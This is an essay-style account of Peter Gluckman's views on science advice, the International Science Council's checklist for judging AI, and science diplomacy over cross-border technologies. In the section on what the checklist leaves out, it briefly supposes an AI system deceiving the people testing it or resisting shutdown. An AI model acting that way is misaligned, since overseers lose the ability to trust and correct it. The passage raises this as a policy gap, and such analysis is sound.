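# Peter Gluckman on science advice and the governance of AI

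## How Gluckman came to think about science advice, 2009 to 2021

Sir Peter Gluckman (born 1949) is a New Zealand paediatrician and biomedical scientist who has spent the later part of his career on science advice, which means supplying scientific evidence to inform government decisions. He was the first Chief Science Advisor to New Zealand's prime minister, from 2009 to 2018, and president of the International Science Council (ISC), a world body of academies and scientific unions, from 2021 to 2026. As president he wrote and spoke about how governments should judge and govern artificial intelligence. Much of what he argued came from a view of science advice he had formed on more local matters, such as fluoride in the water supply and traces of drugs in rented houses.

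Between those two posts, and overlapping with both, Gluckman chaired the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA), which grew out of a conference he hosted in Auckland in August 2014. He remained chair until 2021. INGSA runs workshops and regional chapters for people who advise governments or study how others do it. In *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (2019), a set of lecture slides, Gluckman put its membership at more than 4,000 people in over 75 countries. INGSA works under the auspices of the ISC, a non-governmental organisation based in Paris. The ISC was formed in 2018 by the merger of the International Council for Science and the International Social Science Council. In October 2026 it had 266 members, all of them organisations.

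Gluckman's presidency of the International Science Council (ISC) lasted two years longer than planned. He took office in October 2021 for a three-year term, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Peter Gluckman president of International Science Council*. The ISC then decided to stagger the terms of its governing board, so that half the members would change every two years. It had no president-elect, and most members of the ISC wanted some continuity, according to its *Proposal for transition to staggered ISC Governing Board terms of office* (2023). In March 2024 the members approved a plan that kept Gluckman in office until October 2026, with 90.6% of the weighted votes in favour, according to the ISC's *Extraordinary General Assembly 28–29 February 2024 Results of the vote* (2024). Robbert Dijkgraaf, a mathematical physicist and former Dutch education minister, succeeded him at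 the ISC's Beijing meeting that month, as Linthorst reported in *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap* (2026). Documents from mid-2026 refer to both men as president. The Science Council of Japan's *Meeting with President of the International Science Council (July 13, 2026)* (2026) records a visit from Gluckman as president. A month earlier, an ISC committee had put "President" beside Dijkgraaf's name in a table of the board members who would stay on until 2028.

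### Advice from inside government

The New Zealand post had an unusual constitutional status, which Gluckman described in *Post-normal science advising in an era of post-normal policy formation* (2014), his opening speech at the Auckland conference. Technically he was an advisory committee with one member, neither a civil servant nor a political appointee, and he kept his university salary and an academic's freedom to speak. His job covered the public understanding of science, the use of evidence in policy, science diplomacy (using scientific expertise to reach diplomatic goals) and anything else the prime minister wanted to ask about. A ministry ran the country's research system. Gluckman thought this separation mattered because an adviser who keeps pressing for research money starts to look like a lobbyist for scientists, and his advice on everything else then carries less weight.

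Gluckman valued direct access to ministers. When a government commissions an academy or an expert panel, someone has already framed the question, and the report enters the policy process at a single point. An adviser with an office near the minister's can contribute while an idea is half-formed and return to it at each later stage. In *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making*, a talk to the Royal Society of New South Wales, Gluckman (2018) said he could talk to the prime minister or other ministers on any day. He still saw a role for academies, which are more independent than an insider and better placed to write long deliberative reports. In his experience, though, too many of those reports go unread because nobody checked beforehand whether the government wanted an answer.

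Gluckman came to see advice as a craft separate from research. In an October 2018 address to a Sydney audience, he argued that linking science and policy takes particular structures, rules and skills (Gluckman, 2018). He described four roles. Some people generate knowledge, others synthesise it, brokers carry it to policymakers and bring back the policymakers' needs, and evaluators look at what a policy did. A good researcher may be a poor broker, since scientists, he said, are good at defining problems but tend to arrive with one fixed solution that no government could adopt, and are then surprised when ministers turn it down.

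### Why evidence does not settle a policy question

Gluckman dislikes the phrase "evidence-based policy". He called it naive in 2014 and had stopped using it by 2018. Part of his reason is that analysts, lobbyists, journalists, legislators and ministers all influence one another at once as policy is made, and public opinion, ideology and election promises affect the result along with any evidence. He dismisses as a myth the textbook cycle in which officials identify a problem, design a response, carry it out and evaluate it. He observed that anecdote and personal observation are the main influences on most politicians.

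The rest of his reason has to do with science itself. Advisers once dealt mostly with contained technical matters, such as how to manage a fish stock or whether to adopt a new medical technology. Governments now face questions about whole systems, such as the climate or a population's eating habits. Some unknowns in these systems will remain however much research anyone does, and the answers come as probabilities. Gluckman called this situation "post-normal", a term he took from the philosopher Jerome Ravetz. Science is post-normal when the facts are uncertain, people dispute the values involved, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. Ministers want certainty, but scientists tell them that more research is needed, which doesn't help ministers who have to decide anyway.

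He also noticed that in such disputes people often argue about the science when they really disagree about something else. He thought the dispute over climate change was mostly an economic one, about what one generation owes the next and what rich countries owe poor ones. He told climate sceptics so when he met them, and thought this worked better than giving them more data, which can harden their position. This is plausible, but it leaves the adviser to decide which disputes are really about values. In the 2014 speech, Gluckman listed fluoride, genetically modified food, climate change and the ethics of stem cell research as controversies in which the science was largely settled. The last is an ethical question, not a scientific one. Including it was probably a slip, but it shows how easily an adviser can confuse the two kinds of dispute.

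### The knowledge broker

If evidence informs a decision without settling it, somebody has to present the evidence and somebody else has to decide. Gluckman took his model from the political scientist Roger Pielke, whose book *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes advisers who want a particular outcome from advisers who lay out the choices. Gluckman's knowledge broker lays out the choices. The broker tells the government what is known, what is not known and where the scientific consensus lies, and gives reasons if the advice goes beyond that consensus. Gluckman thought that "We do not know" is often the most important thing a government can hear. The broker then presents the options, always including doing nothing, and explains the risks, trade-offs and consequences outside the science for each. Gluckman preferred to stop there and make no recommendation, because weighing one group's loss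 against another's gain is the job of people whom voters can remove.

This is an argument from democratic legitimacy. In *The art of science advice to government*, an article in Nature in March 2014, Gluckman also argued from effectiveness that a broker is more likely than an advocate to win the trust of politicians and officials. The two arguments usually support the same conduct, but they can conflict. An adviser who wants above all to keep a minister's trust has a motive to soften unwelcome findings, which the argument from legitimacy does not justify. Gluckman partly recognised this difficulty. He held that an adviser needs the trust of the public and the media as well as the minister's, and admitted that these are in tension. Yet he also thought it catastrophic for an adviser to fight the government in public.

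In May 2018, in his last weeks in office, Gluckman followed the model, and went a little beyond it, in a report called *Methamphetamine contamination in residential properties*. Under a 2017 national standard, a New Zealand house needed cleaning if its surfaces carried more than 1.5 micrograms of methamphetamine per 100 square centimetres. Housing New Zealand, the state landlord, was evicting tenants and stripping houses based on such tests. Gluckman distinguished houses where someone had manufactured the drug from houses where someone had only smoked it, and found no evidence that residue from smoking had made later occupants ill. He proposed raising the level to 15 micrograms and testing only where there was reason to suspect manufacture or very heavy use. The government accepted the advice. Housing New Zealand adopted the higher level, and later that year it apologised to tenants who had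 lost their homes and promised them compensation.

Toxicology alone could not have produced either number. Someone had to decide how wide a safety margin to leave for, say, a small child who crawls on the carpet, and how to weigh that margin against the harm of evicting a family. The lower threshold looked cautious only if nobody counted the evictions. In Gluckman's account, a broker's job is to count them, because they are consequences of an option that lie outside the science. But he did more than lay out options here, since he named a level and the state acted on it.

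Critics of the broker model would object to that, because they think values come into play before the evidence is in. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work Gluckman cites with admiration, has given the best-known version of the argument. Evidence never fully proves a conclusion, so a scientist who draws one always risks error, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad the error would be. A scientist judging whether a house is safe, for example, should ask for a lot of proof of safety if a mistake would poison a child, but also for proof of danger if a mistake would make a family homeless. That moral judgement is part of the science, and scientists make it before a minister sees their findings. An adviser also chooses which disciplines to consult and which options to mention, which narrows the minister's choice.

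Gluckman concedes most of this. He told the Sydney audience that brokerage "can never be absolutely values-free" and that the most important value judgement within science is whether the evidence is sufficient. In Auckland he had gone further, suggesting that the gap between what scientists know and what they conclude may be the most value-laden issue an advisory system has to handle. He also said there that an honest broker should indicate where values have entered the scientific process and leave the openly political judgements to others.

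That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the model more modest than its name suggests, since the broker has to be candid rather than neutral. It works best for formal reports, which outsiders can read and challenge. The methamphetamine report was public, so anyone who thought 15 micrograms too lax could dispute it. It works much less well for private conversations with ministers, the part of the job Gluckman valued most, because nobody outside the room can tell whether the adviser disclosed anything. Gluckman granted that informal advice is harder to check, and relied on the adviser's integrity and the independence of the post. Disclosure also doesn't help with assumptions that the adviser has not noticed, or that the adviser and minister share. Gluckman advised academies to negotiate the question with the government before they start, which makes their reports more useful but also gives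 the government some influence over the framing.

### From single questions to whole technologies

The advice described so far answers questions that somebody has asked or could ask, such as whether a residue is harmful and at what level. New technologies seldom reach governments as questions this specific. Social media and cheap data processing changed friendships, jobs, elections and childhood at about the same time, and no single ministry was responsible for all of it. Gluckman had listed technology assessment and forecasting among the functions of science advice, separate from setting out policy options, but in the Sydney lecture he mentioned it only briefly.

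He took it up at length in 2018 in *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, a report written for INGSA with Kristiann Allen. The report classifies the ways digital change can affect people's wellbeing, so that researchers and officials would know what to examine. One can read this as the broker's first duty on a larger scale. Gluckman had long held that policymakers often see only parts of a system, and that an adviser helps most by showing them how the parts connect. While a technology is still spreading, there may be no agreed list of options to compare, so advisers first need a map of its possible effects.

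The problem of values arises here too, and is arguably worse. The methamphetamine dispute was about where on a scale to draw a line. Classifying effects on wellbeing involves an earlier choice about which effects to include, and a minister may never think to weigh one that the classifiers leave out. Gluckman and a colleague, Hema Sridhar, later drew on the 2018 report when they drafted the ISC's checklist for judging AI.

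## A checklist for judging AI, 2022 to 2024

The checklist began when leading scientists asked whether the ISC would act as an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, given at a reception in Paris in April 2024, Gluckman said they had asked about eighteen months earlier, which would be around October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He found the idea "superficially appealing" and discussed it with policymakers and academics in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels. He came away thinking that it was impractical and that everyone was overlooking a more basic need.

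Gluckman did not name the scientists. A similar proposal was made publicly in March 2023 by Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society; Shivaji Sondhi, an Oxford physicist; and K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. In *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, they asked the G20 group of large economies to start an international study of the subject. The ISC later thanked all three for their help with the checklist, but that doesn't show that the original request came from them.

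Gluckman also did not explain in the speech why the idea was impractical, but his other statements suggest some reasons. He and Hema Sridhar wrote in the International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023) that companies release digital products very soon after developing them, that some properties appear only after release, and that claims for and against AI are hard to assess. He also thought that the risks depend on the use, and argued in *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*, a press release from Koi Tū, the Auckland think tank he directs, that one has to judge a technology in a specific context. An assessor would therefore always have more products and uses to judge, and would reach most of them late. Assessing also means deciding whether a benefit is worth a risk, which Gluckman thought a knowledge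 broker should leave to governments.

Others thought the ISC could do at least part of the job. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published in August 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues looked for an organisation to host a yearly scientific report on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The British government was already running such a report on a one-year mandate. Pouget and colleagues wanted it to have a permanent host, alongside a slower and broader UN process. They found three plausible but imperfect candidates: the ISC, the new network of national AI safety institutes, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries.

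The study rated each candidate on competence, independence, resistance to political and commercial disputes, and global inclusiveness. The ISC scored "strong" on independence and inclusiveness, which gave it more top marks than either rival. It is non-governmental, works closely with the UN and has members worldwide, including China, which does not belong to the OECD. Pouget and colleagues were less sure of its competence, because the ISC had only recently begun substantial work on AI. It also raises money project by project, so it would need new funders and might be sensitive to their wishes. AI companies hold much of the data that such a report needs, and it was unclear whether the ISC would have as much leverage with them as a government.

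The study offered the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, an ISC body, as a model. Its member countries pay for it and set its main directions, while scientists do the work. Governments don't negotiate over its findings, so a similar body for AI could adapt quickly. But governments may also feel less bound to act on findings they didn't negotiate. Talks on marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean have dragged on since 2002.

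This was a narrower job than the one Gluckman had turned down, because the scientists writing the report would summarise existing research rather than judge each new technology. The British government showed that it was feasible by commissioning its report in November 2023 and presenting an interim version the following May. Gluckman's objection is convincing against judging technologies one by one but weaker against a yearly review, where it is mostly about money and staff, which the British government had and the ISC would have had to find. He made his choice, though, before anyone had shown that such a review could work.

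### Between principles and rules

Gluckman thought everyone was overlooking the need for something to connect principles with rules. UNESCO, the OECD and others had published principles for AI, and in November 2023 the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit added the Bletchley Declaration. Gluckman said in Paris that such principles are fairly easy to write and have little practical effect. But he thought it "almost meaningless" to jump from principles to general regulation of a technology that moves so fast. "What would you regulate and why?" he asked. The ISC papers call the space between principles and regulation an "ontological gap". For example, an official may agree that AI should be fair and respect privacy, but not know how to decide whether schools should use a particular tutoring program.

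Earlier, in *Will science and technology drive New Zealand's future thinking?*, Gluckman (2023) complained that the country had regulated genetic modification tightly and left social media almost entirely to the market. He thought both approaches had failed, because the risks of genetic modification had turned out to be low, while digital technology had affected everything from democracy to mental health. He wanted governments to revise their rules as they learned more about a technology. To do that, they need a regular way to find out what has changed, such as a checklist.

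Gluckman's case against general regulation was a little overstated. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed the month before he spoke, distinguishes between uses. It sets stricter duties for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan than for most other software. In the International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), he and Sridhar acknowledged that such laws were more enforceable than principles, but called them "somewhat narrow". They hoped organisations would use the checklist for the impact assessments the Act requires.

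### What is on the list

In Paris, Gluckman gave much of the credit to Sridhar, who led the writing. She had been chief science adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Defence and was by then a senior research fellow at the University of Auckland. The ISC published their draft in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, and the final guide in April 2024. The guide has 74 items in five groups, each with one or more questions. The table paraphrases some of them.

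| Group | Items | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (of individuals, social life and civic life) | 29 | Could users come to rely on the system too much? Does it affect meaningful human contact? Can anyone be held accountable if an algorithm does harm? |
| Trade and economy | 9 | Would a breakdown disrupt essential services? Does the system widen digital inequalities? |
| Environment | 2 | Does the system use more energy than it saves? Where does the energy come from? |
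| Geopolitics | 7 | Does the system have military as well as civilian uses? Do technology companies now hold powers that once belonged to states? |
| Technology | 27 | Is the dataset representative? How autonomous is the system? Can anyone predict jumps in its capability? |

Most of the list comes from two earlier documents. The web version of the International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* marks the origin of each item. Seventeen items come from the 2018 report on digital wellbeing, and nearly all of those concern individuals and society. Another 38, including all but one of the technology items, come from the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems. The remaining 19, including everything on geopolitics and the environment, come from consultation and a literature review.

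Because the OECD's purpose was to classify systems, many of the technology items are descriptive, such as how large a dataset is or whether its format is standardised, and don't indicate whether anyone will benefit or suffer. These items also limit how far the list applies beyond AI. Gluckman said that the list would need only minor amendments for a technology like synthetic biology, but according to a footnote in the guide, users will have to revise the technology items, which are more than a third of the total, for anything other than AI.

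The main instruction for using the list is that no item takes priority and users should examine them all. Gluckman compared this to a pilot's preflight checks, which are required even when the pilot thinks there is nothing to check. Officials should likewise consider every item, even if some turn out to be irrelevant, so that they don't look only at the effects they already had in mind. A trade ministry, for example, would have to think about loneliness, and a health ministry about energy use.

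### From draft to guide

The draft had 66 items. After receiving comments, Gluckman and Sridhar added ten and dropped two. The new items cover the scientific system (whether AI damages research integrity or trust in science), the misuse of Indigenous knowledge, military uses of civilian technology, social licence, the digital divide, energy sources, and conflicting regulation between blocs of countries. The other three concern self-expression, dependence on machines and barriers between systems that could hinder trade.

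The new item on barriers partly replaces the dropped item on trade agreements. The other dropped item, equity, covered whether a technology would increase or reduce economic, social, educational and geographical inequality. The new item on the digital divide is narrower, since a technology could give everyone equal access and still increase economic inequality. Some smaller edits also removed useful details. The draft covered whether anyone had methods to deal with "unforeseen emergent properties", while the guide covers only methods for evaluating a system's output. The draft also included the direction in which a system might affect human rights. The guide omits this, though Gluckman wanted the list to cover benefits as well as harms.

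The larger change concerned who would maintain the list. In the draft, the International Science Council planned to "produce and maintain" it and, depending on the response, to form a working group of experts from different disciplines and regions to develop it further. The guide reports an enthusiastic response but doesn't mention a working group, and it says only "produce". It reuses part of the draft's description of the group's expertise, from technology assessment to sociology, to describe the fields in which the list might be relevant. The council still called the list "adaptive and evolving" but did not say who would revise it.

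This matters because regular review was one of the checklist's selling points. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, a press release about the draft, Sridhar suggested that users could record their assessment of a technology, then return to it in a year or two to see whether the risks had materialised. A government can do that by itself, but someone has to write new questions if the technology develops in ways the existing ones don't cover.

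### An example: a chatbot companion for teenagers

To see how the checklist works in practice, suppose a company wants to offer 13- to 17-year-olds an AI companion, an app that acts as a friend, remembers what the user tells it and is available at any hour. An official goes through the checklist to assess it. The table covers ten of the 74 items. Its entries are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

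| Item | What it brings up |
|---|---|
| Impacted stakeholders | Teenagers, and also their parents, friends and teachers |
| Users' AI competency | Whether a 13-year-old understands what the "friend" is, and who explains it |
| Mental health | The app might relieve loneliness or make it worse |
| Human development | A companion that never takes offence may teach a teenager little about handling a quarrel |
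| Social interaction | Whether the app replaces time with other people, and what happens if a user falls in love with it |
| Autonomy | Whether users start to depend on it for decisions |
| Personal health care | Whether it offers to diagnose depression, say, and meets medical standards if it does |
| Privacy | Who protects a user's secrets if one company runs the app and another supplies the model |
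| Business model | That a private company runs it |
| Degree of human involvement | Whether a person steps in when a user mentions self-harm |

The list is useful here because it makes an official who had thought of the app as a data protection matter consider child development, and one who was alarmed by it consider that it might help some lonely teenagers. It also shows that intervening over self-harm conflicts with privacy, because nobody can step in unless a person or a program monitors conversations that a teenager would want to keep private.

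The business model item is disappointing. It covers which business function the system serves and whether the setting is private, public or non-profit, but not how the company makes its money. If the company earns more the longer teenagers stay in the app, it has a motive to make them dependent, and that may be the most important fact about the product.

The official must then decide, without help from the list, whether comfort for some users outweighs lost social practice for others, how much evidence to demand, and whether the company should have to provide it. Three officials could answer every question the same way, and one could then choose a ban, another an age limit and the third no action. Counting the bad answers wouldn't settle the choice, because dependence on the app comes up under several items and would be counted several times. Gluckman and Sridhar recognised this kind of overlap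 and gave the example of disinformation, which affects both individuals and relations between states.

### What the list leaves out

The checklist deliberately has no weights, thresholds or decision rule. In the guide, the International Science Council said it did not intend to lay down a regulatory regime, and suggested that governments could use the list to set their own risk thresholds. This is again the knowledge broker's position, which is sensible for a list meant for countries with very different values. The checklist therefore fills only part of the gap Gluckman identified. It helps an official turn a principle into good questions, but she still has to turn the answers into a rule. The question "What would you regulate and why?" concerns that second step.

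The rule against priorities is harder to defend, because the guide has no later stage at which people decide what matters most, and so the format of a dataset has the same standing as human rights. The rule would be good advice if it meant only that people should look at everything before making that decision. The comparison with a pilot is also weak here, because nobody has to use the ISC's list and no answer on it stops a product from being released. Pilots have to run their checks, which have right answers, and a wrong one can keep the plane on the ground.

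The problem is most serious for the worst risks. Gluckman and Sridhar wrote in both versions that some harms from AI "could be existential in magnitude", and that enough credible experts were worried to justify a relatively precautionary approach. Yet the list barely covers the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. It has items on how autonomously a system acts, whether humans oversee it and whether anyone can predict jumps in capability, but none on whether a system might deceive the people testing it or whether its developers could shut it down if it resisted. These questions are missing even though the people the ISC consulted included Rees, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who also co-wrote the Carnegie study.

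Gluckman would probably reply that this worry already gets plenty of attention. In the Koi Tū release he called for a discussion that goes beyond whether AI will "create a nirvana or destroy the world". He thought the meaning of a harmful use had widened from a weapon that kills people to include damage to society, mental health and democracy. That is a good reason to have many items on those subjects, but it doesn't justify having so few on loss of control, or giving them no special standing. If one possible harm is far worse and less reversible than the rest, a bad answer on it should halt the process whatever the other answers are.

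Some commenters on the draft suggested adding case studies to test the list. Gluckman and Sridhar declined, saying that it would be a lot of work, that examples might narrow people's ideas of how to use the list, and that policymakers could do it better with experts from their own countries. The last reason is fair, since a companion chatbot may raise different concerns in Japan and in Brazil. But one or two worked cases would have done little harm, and might have exposed faults like the business model question. The guide calls the list a "validated" taxonomy, although the only validation it reports is consultation and favourable comment. The draft's claim that better decisions "are more likely" if people consider every domain became "seem more likely" in the guide, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

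### Reception and use

The International Science Council (ISC) launched the guide as science ministers gathered in Paris for an OECD meeting in April 2024. New Zealand's science minister, Judith Collins, was the special guest at the launch. According to the ISC's *Unlocking the Future* (2024), the council planned to share the guide at a ministerial lunch on AI, and it offered the checklist as an editable spreadsheet. HCAMag's *New Zealand researchers lead framework for AI use*, a trade press article, had earlier recommended the draft to companies that were writing their own AI policies.

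There is much less evidence that anyone used it. The International Science Council's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), which covers the period to December 2024, calls the guide an "essential resource" but names no government or UN body that had applied it. The ISC was still advertising the spreadsheet in 2025 in *Science and AI for the SDGs*, a set of slides for a UN forum on science and technology. By then its new work on AI had turned to other subjects. The ISC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes studies of how countries are adopting AI in research and a series of introductory AI primers. No government or UN body is known to have used the checklist to reach a decision up to 2026, though officials could have used it without reporting it.

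## Governing technologies that cross borders, 2024 to 2026

A government that works through the ISC's checklist may decide that a product is harmful but be unable to do much about it because its maker is in another country. From 2024 Gluckman treated this as a problem for science diplomacy. He distinguishes science diplomacy, which has diplomatic goals, from ordinary scientific cooperation, in which researchers from several countries work together for the sake of the research.

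He developed his argument over several speeches and articles and never set it out step by step. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI, synthetic biology and quantum technology cross borders easily, so no state can govern them alone.
2. Companies develop much of this technology, and they largely escape national rules.
3. The United Nations cannot fill the gap, because its founders designed it for the world of 1945.
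4. States act from self-interest.
5. Governments will therefore cooperate over these technologies only when they believe that cooperation serves them.

### How the argument developed

In autumn 2024, Vaughan Turekian and Gluckman argued in *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles* that the conditions that had favoured science diplomacy after the Cold War were disappearing. Both had worked on science diplomacy inside government, Turekian as science adviser to the US secretary of state. Governments had expected trade under common rules to reduce tensions, but technology had become so important to defence and economic strength that many were restricting scientific exchange. Turekian and Gluckman suggested the word "technopole" for a power distinguished by its approach to technology and innovation, as the Cold War blocs were by ideology. Their main example was China, which had gone from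 actively promoting global science to relying more on itself.

Their essay left open whether science diplomacy could serve both a country's own interests and the global commons, such as the climate and the oceans, which no state can manage alone. That September, speaking on his own at UN headquarters in *Building Bridges through science diplomacy*, Gluckman said more firmly that science diplomacy has to serve the nation first, and that part of its job at home is to show governments that protecting the commons is in their interest. In November he told the World Science Forum in Budapest that AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology are not confined by national borders. That speech, *Advancing science diplomacy through the International Decade of Sciences for Sustainable Development* (2024), also contains his plainest advice about the large technology companies, that scientists must engage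 with them.

Gluckman was most pessimistic about the UN in March 2025, when he told science advisers from EU foreign ministries in Paris that the multilateral system was no longer fit for purpose and that effective change was unlikely soon (*Science diplomacy and the global state of affairs*, 2025). He argued that everything in the system depends on sovereign states, and "Governments in the end are not that altruistic". He thought science diplomacy's greatest success had been persuading countries that cooperation was in their own interest, as with the Paris climate agreement of 2015. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol was a cautionary example. In his and Turekian's account, diplomats agreed on national greenhouse gas targets before Americans had agreed among themselves that they wanted to act, and domestic politics prevailed.

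Gluckman (2026) wrote in *Science diplomacy*, an April 2026 article for the European Research Council, that science diplomacy must generally start from national interests, even when its goals are global, or "it will likely fail". He also described AI, quantum technology, synthetic biology and communication technology as "a new set of global commons issues". He said these views were his own and not necessarily those of the ISC, of which he was still president.

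### What he proposed

Since Gluckman did not expect the UN to reform itself, most of his remedies work around it or feed into it from outside. One is for like-minded countries to go ahead together. Turekian and Gluckman's example was AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose members are building submarines and working together on AI, quantum technology, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. They thought it could be the template for a technology-based free-trade bloc around the Pacific. AUKUS shows that states will share sensitive technology when it makes them safer. But it is a poor model for governing a commons, because its members are preparing for conflict with China, and the better they prepare, the more reason China has to speed up its own efforts.

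Their other example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is more promising because it didn't require China or the United States to sign an agreement. Any company that offers services to people in the EU must follow the regulation's rules on personal data, wherever the company has its offices.

Gluckman also wanted more track 2 diplomacy, conducted informally by experts and non-governmental bodies, to support the track 1 diplomacy of governments. His favourite precedent is the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which one of the ISC's predecessors sponsored. Scientists from dozens of countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took coordinated measurements of the Earth. In 1959 the twelve of those countries that had been active in Antarctica signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity there and sets territorial claims aside. Governments can also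 make the first approach. In the Budapest speech Gluckman recalled that the superpowers had asked scientific organisations to help create the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria where scientists from both blocs worked.

He considers the ISC the natural body to do such work today. As its president, he had a stake in that conclusion, but he was also frank about its weaknesses. He told his Paris audience that scientists were too divided, partly by "institutional egos", to speak with one voice.

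Shared technical standards are a less dramatic remedy and probably a more practical one. Turekian and Gluckman pointed to CODATA and the World Data System, which set standards for how researchers collect, manage and use data, as places where rival countries could still find common ground. They hoped that coordinated standards for AI would also reduce inequalities between rich and poor countries and help with privacy and copyright. Shared standards also serve countries' own interests by making trade easier. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made this argument in Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), he said that if countries agree on how to test AI systems and measure risk, a start-up in New Delhi can expand worldwide with confidence. However, agreeing on a test is easier than agreeing on which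 results should keep a product off the market, and the ISC's checklist also stopped short of setting that threshold.

Finally, Gluckman wanted science advisers in every foreign ministry. He wrote in 2026 that only a minority of countries outside Europe had more than token expertise of this kind. This may be the most needed of his proposals. If governments cooperate only when they see a benefit, somebody has to point it out, and a colleague in the ministry can do that earlier and more often than an outside academy can.

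The science diplomat in these speeches sets out to show that cooperation serves the country. This role fits poorly with Gluckman's model of the knowledge broker, who leaves the choice to others. Cooperation may usually serve the country, but when it doesn't, an honest broker would have to tell the minister, and Gluckman does not discuss that case.

### How much control states have lost

Borders limit the development of these technologies more than their effects. People can use an AI model from almost anywhere, and once a company has published a model for download, nobody can recall the copies. But training a leading model takes specialised chips and very large data centres, which are subject to the laws of the country they are in. Governments can also restrict the export of quantum computers, which are rare and delicate. Synthetic biology is harder to contain because a genetic sequence can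 be sent as a computer file and an engineered organism can spread by itself. Grouping the three technologies together shows why no country is safe alone, but it obscures how much more control some countries have than others.

In Paris, Gluckman said that some companies had as much global influence as many states, or more, because so much innovation had moved into private hands. He and Turekian gave the example of Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network and, in their view, had overridden American interests in the war in Ukraine. Their other example was social media companies' slowness to follow EU rules, which they said led to the arrest of Telegram's chief executive in Paris in August 2024.

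Starlink is the better example, since one businessman controlled a service that an army at war had come to depend on. The Telegram case suggests the opposite, since French police, in a criminal investigation under French law, arrested the head of a global company headquartered in Dubai. The data protection law is further evidence that a large market can regulate foreign firms. New Zealand, with five million people, can't do this nearly as easily, and Gluckman's description fits countries like his own better than it fits the EU, China or the United States.

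American policy in 2026 suggests that governments often lacked the will to regulate AI. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Many of the most important AI companies are American, so the US government had the most power over them, but it preferred light regulation. This weakens Gluckman's argument that companies are beyond governments' reach but supports his argument about self-interest, because a country that leads in a technology has the most to lose from slowing it down.

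### Can self-interest protect a commons?

Gluckman wants to persuade selfish states that cooperating is in their interests. No country was immune to Covid, he said in Paris, and none will be immune to climate change. This is true, but it doesn't prove that cooperating is in each country's interest. A country can suffer from a problem and still do best by letting others pay to solve it, which economists call free riding. Each state would like the others to cut their emissions while its own factories carry on.

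Gluckman puts much of the blame on short-term thinking by voters and politicians. Thinking further ahead helps when costs come before benefits, but a far-sighted government can still free ride. The temptation is stronger with AI, because a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons and remain exposed to whatever they build.

Starting from national interest can protect the commons, but only if an agreement changes what each state has an interest in doing. Inspections can do this by letting a state restrain itself without fear that its rival is cheating. Penalties for staying outside the agreement can also do this. Gluckman says very little about either. His remedies mostly help governments talk, share evidence and recognise interests they already have.

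Gluckman often lists the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, alongside the Antarctic Treaty as a Cold War example, but the Protocol is a much better precedent for AI because it dealt with a commercial industry. Hardly anyone made money on the Antarctic continent in the 1950s, and expeditions there depended heavily on governments, whereas companies sold the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer all over the world. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals and to restrict trade in them with countries that did not join, which gave reluctant countries a selfish reason to sign. DuPont, the largest producer, had backed international limits in 1986, when it had prospects of selling substitutes.

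The precedent applies to AI in part. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, just as a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, so a treaty would not have to cover everyone at once. But refrigerators worked about as well with the new chemicals as with the old ones. AI may have no such substitute, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often those that make it valuable. For instance, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

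### The UN's scientific panel on AI

Turekian and Gluckman expected little from the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, whatever governments signed there. But governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the summit, which promised a scientific panel on AI. Within a year, on 26 August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the United Nations. The Assembly appointed 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, as Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They first met in March 2026.

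The panel's job is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report that informs policy without recommending any, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General launches call for candidates for AI Scientific Panel*. The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first full report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), they warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. They also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

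Neither Gluckman nor the ISC, which had declined to assess AI itself, appears to have commented on the panel. He did not mention it in his April 2026 article, published eight weeks after the panel first met. The panel is still relevant to his argument because the UN system he called unfit for purpose was able to set up a new scientific body and get a first report from it within two years.

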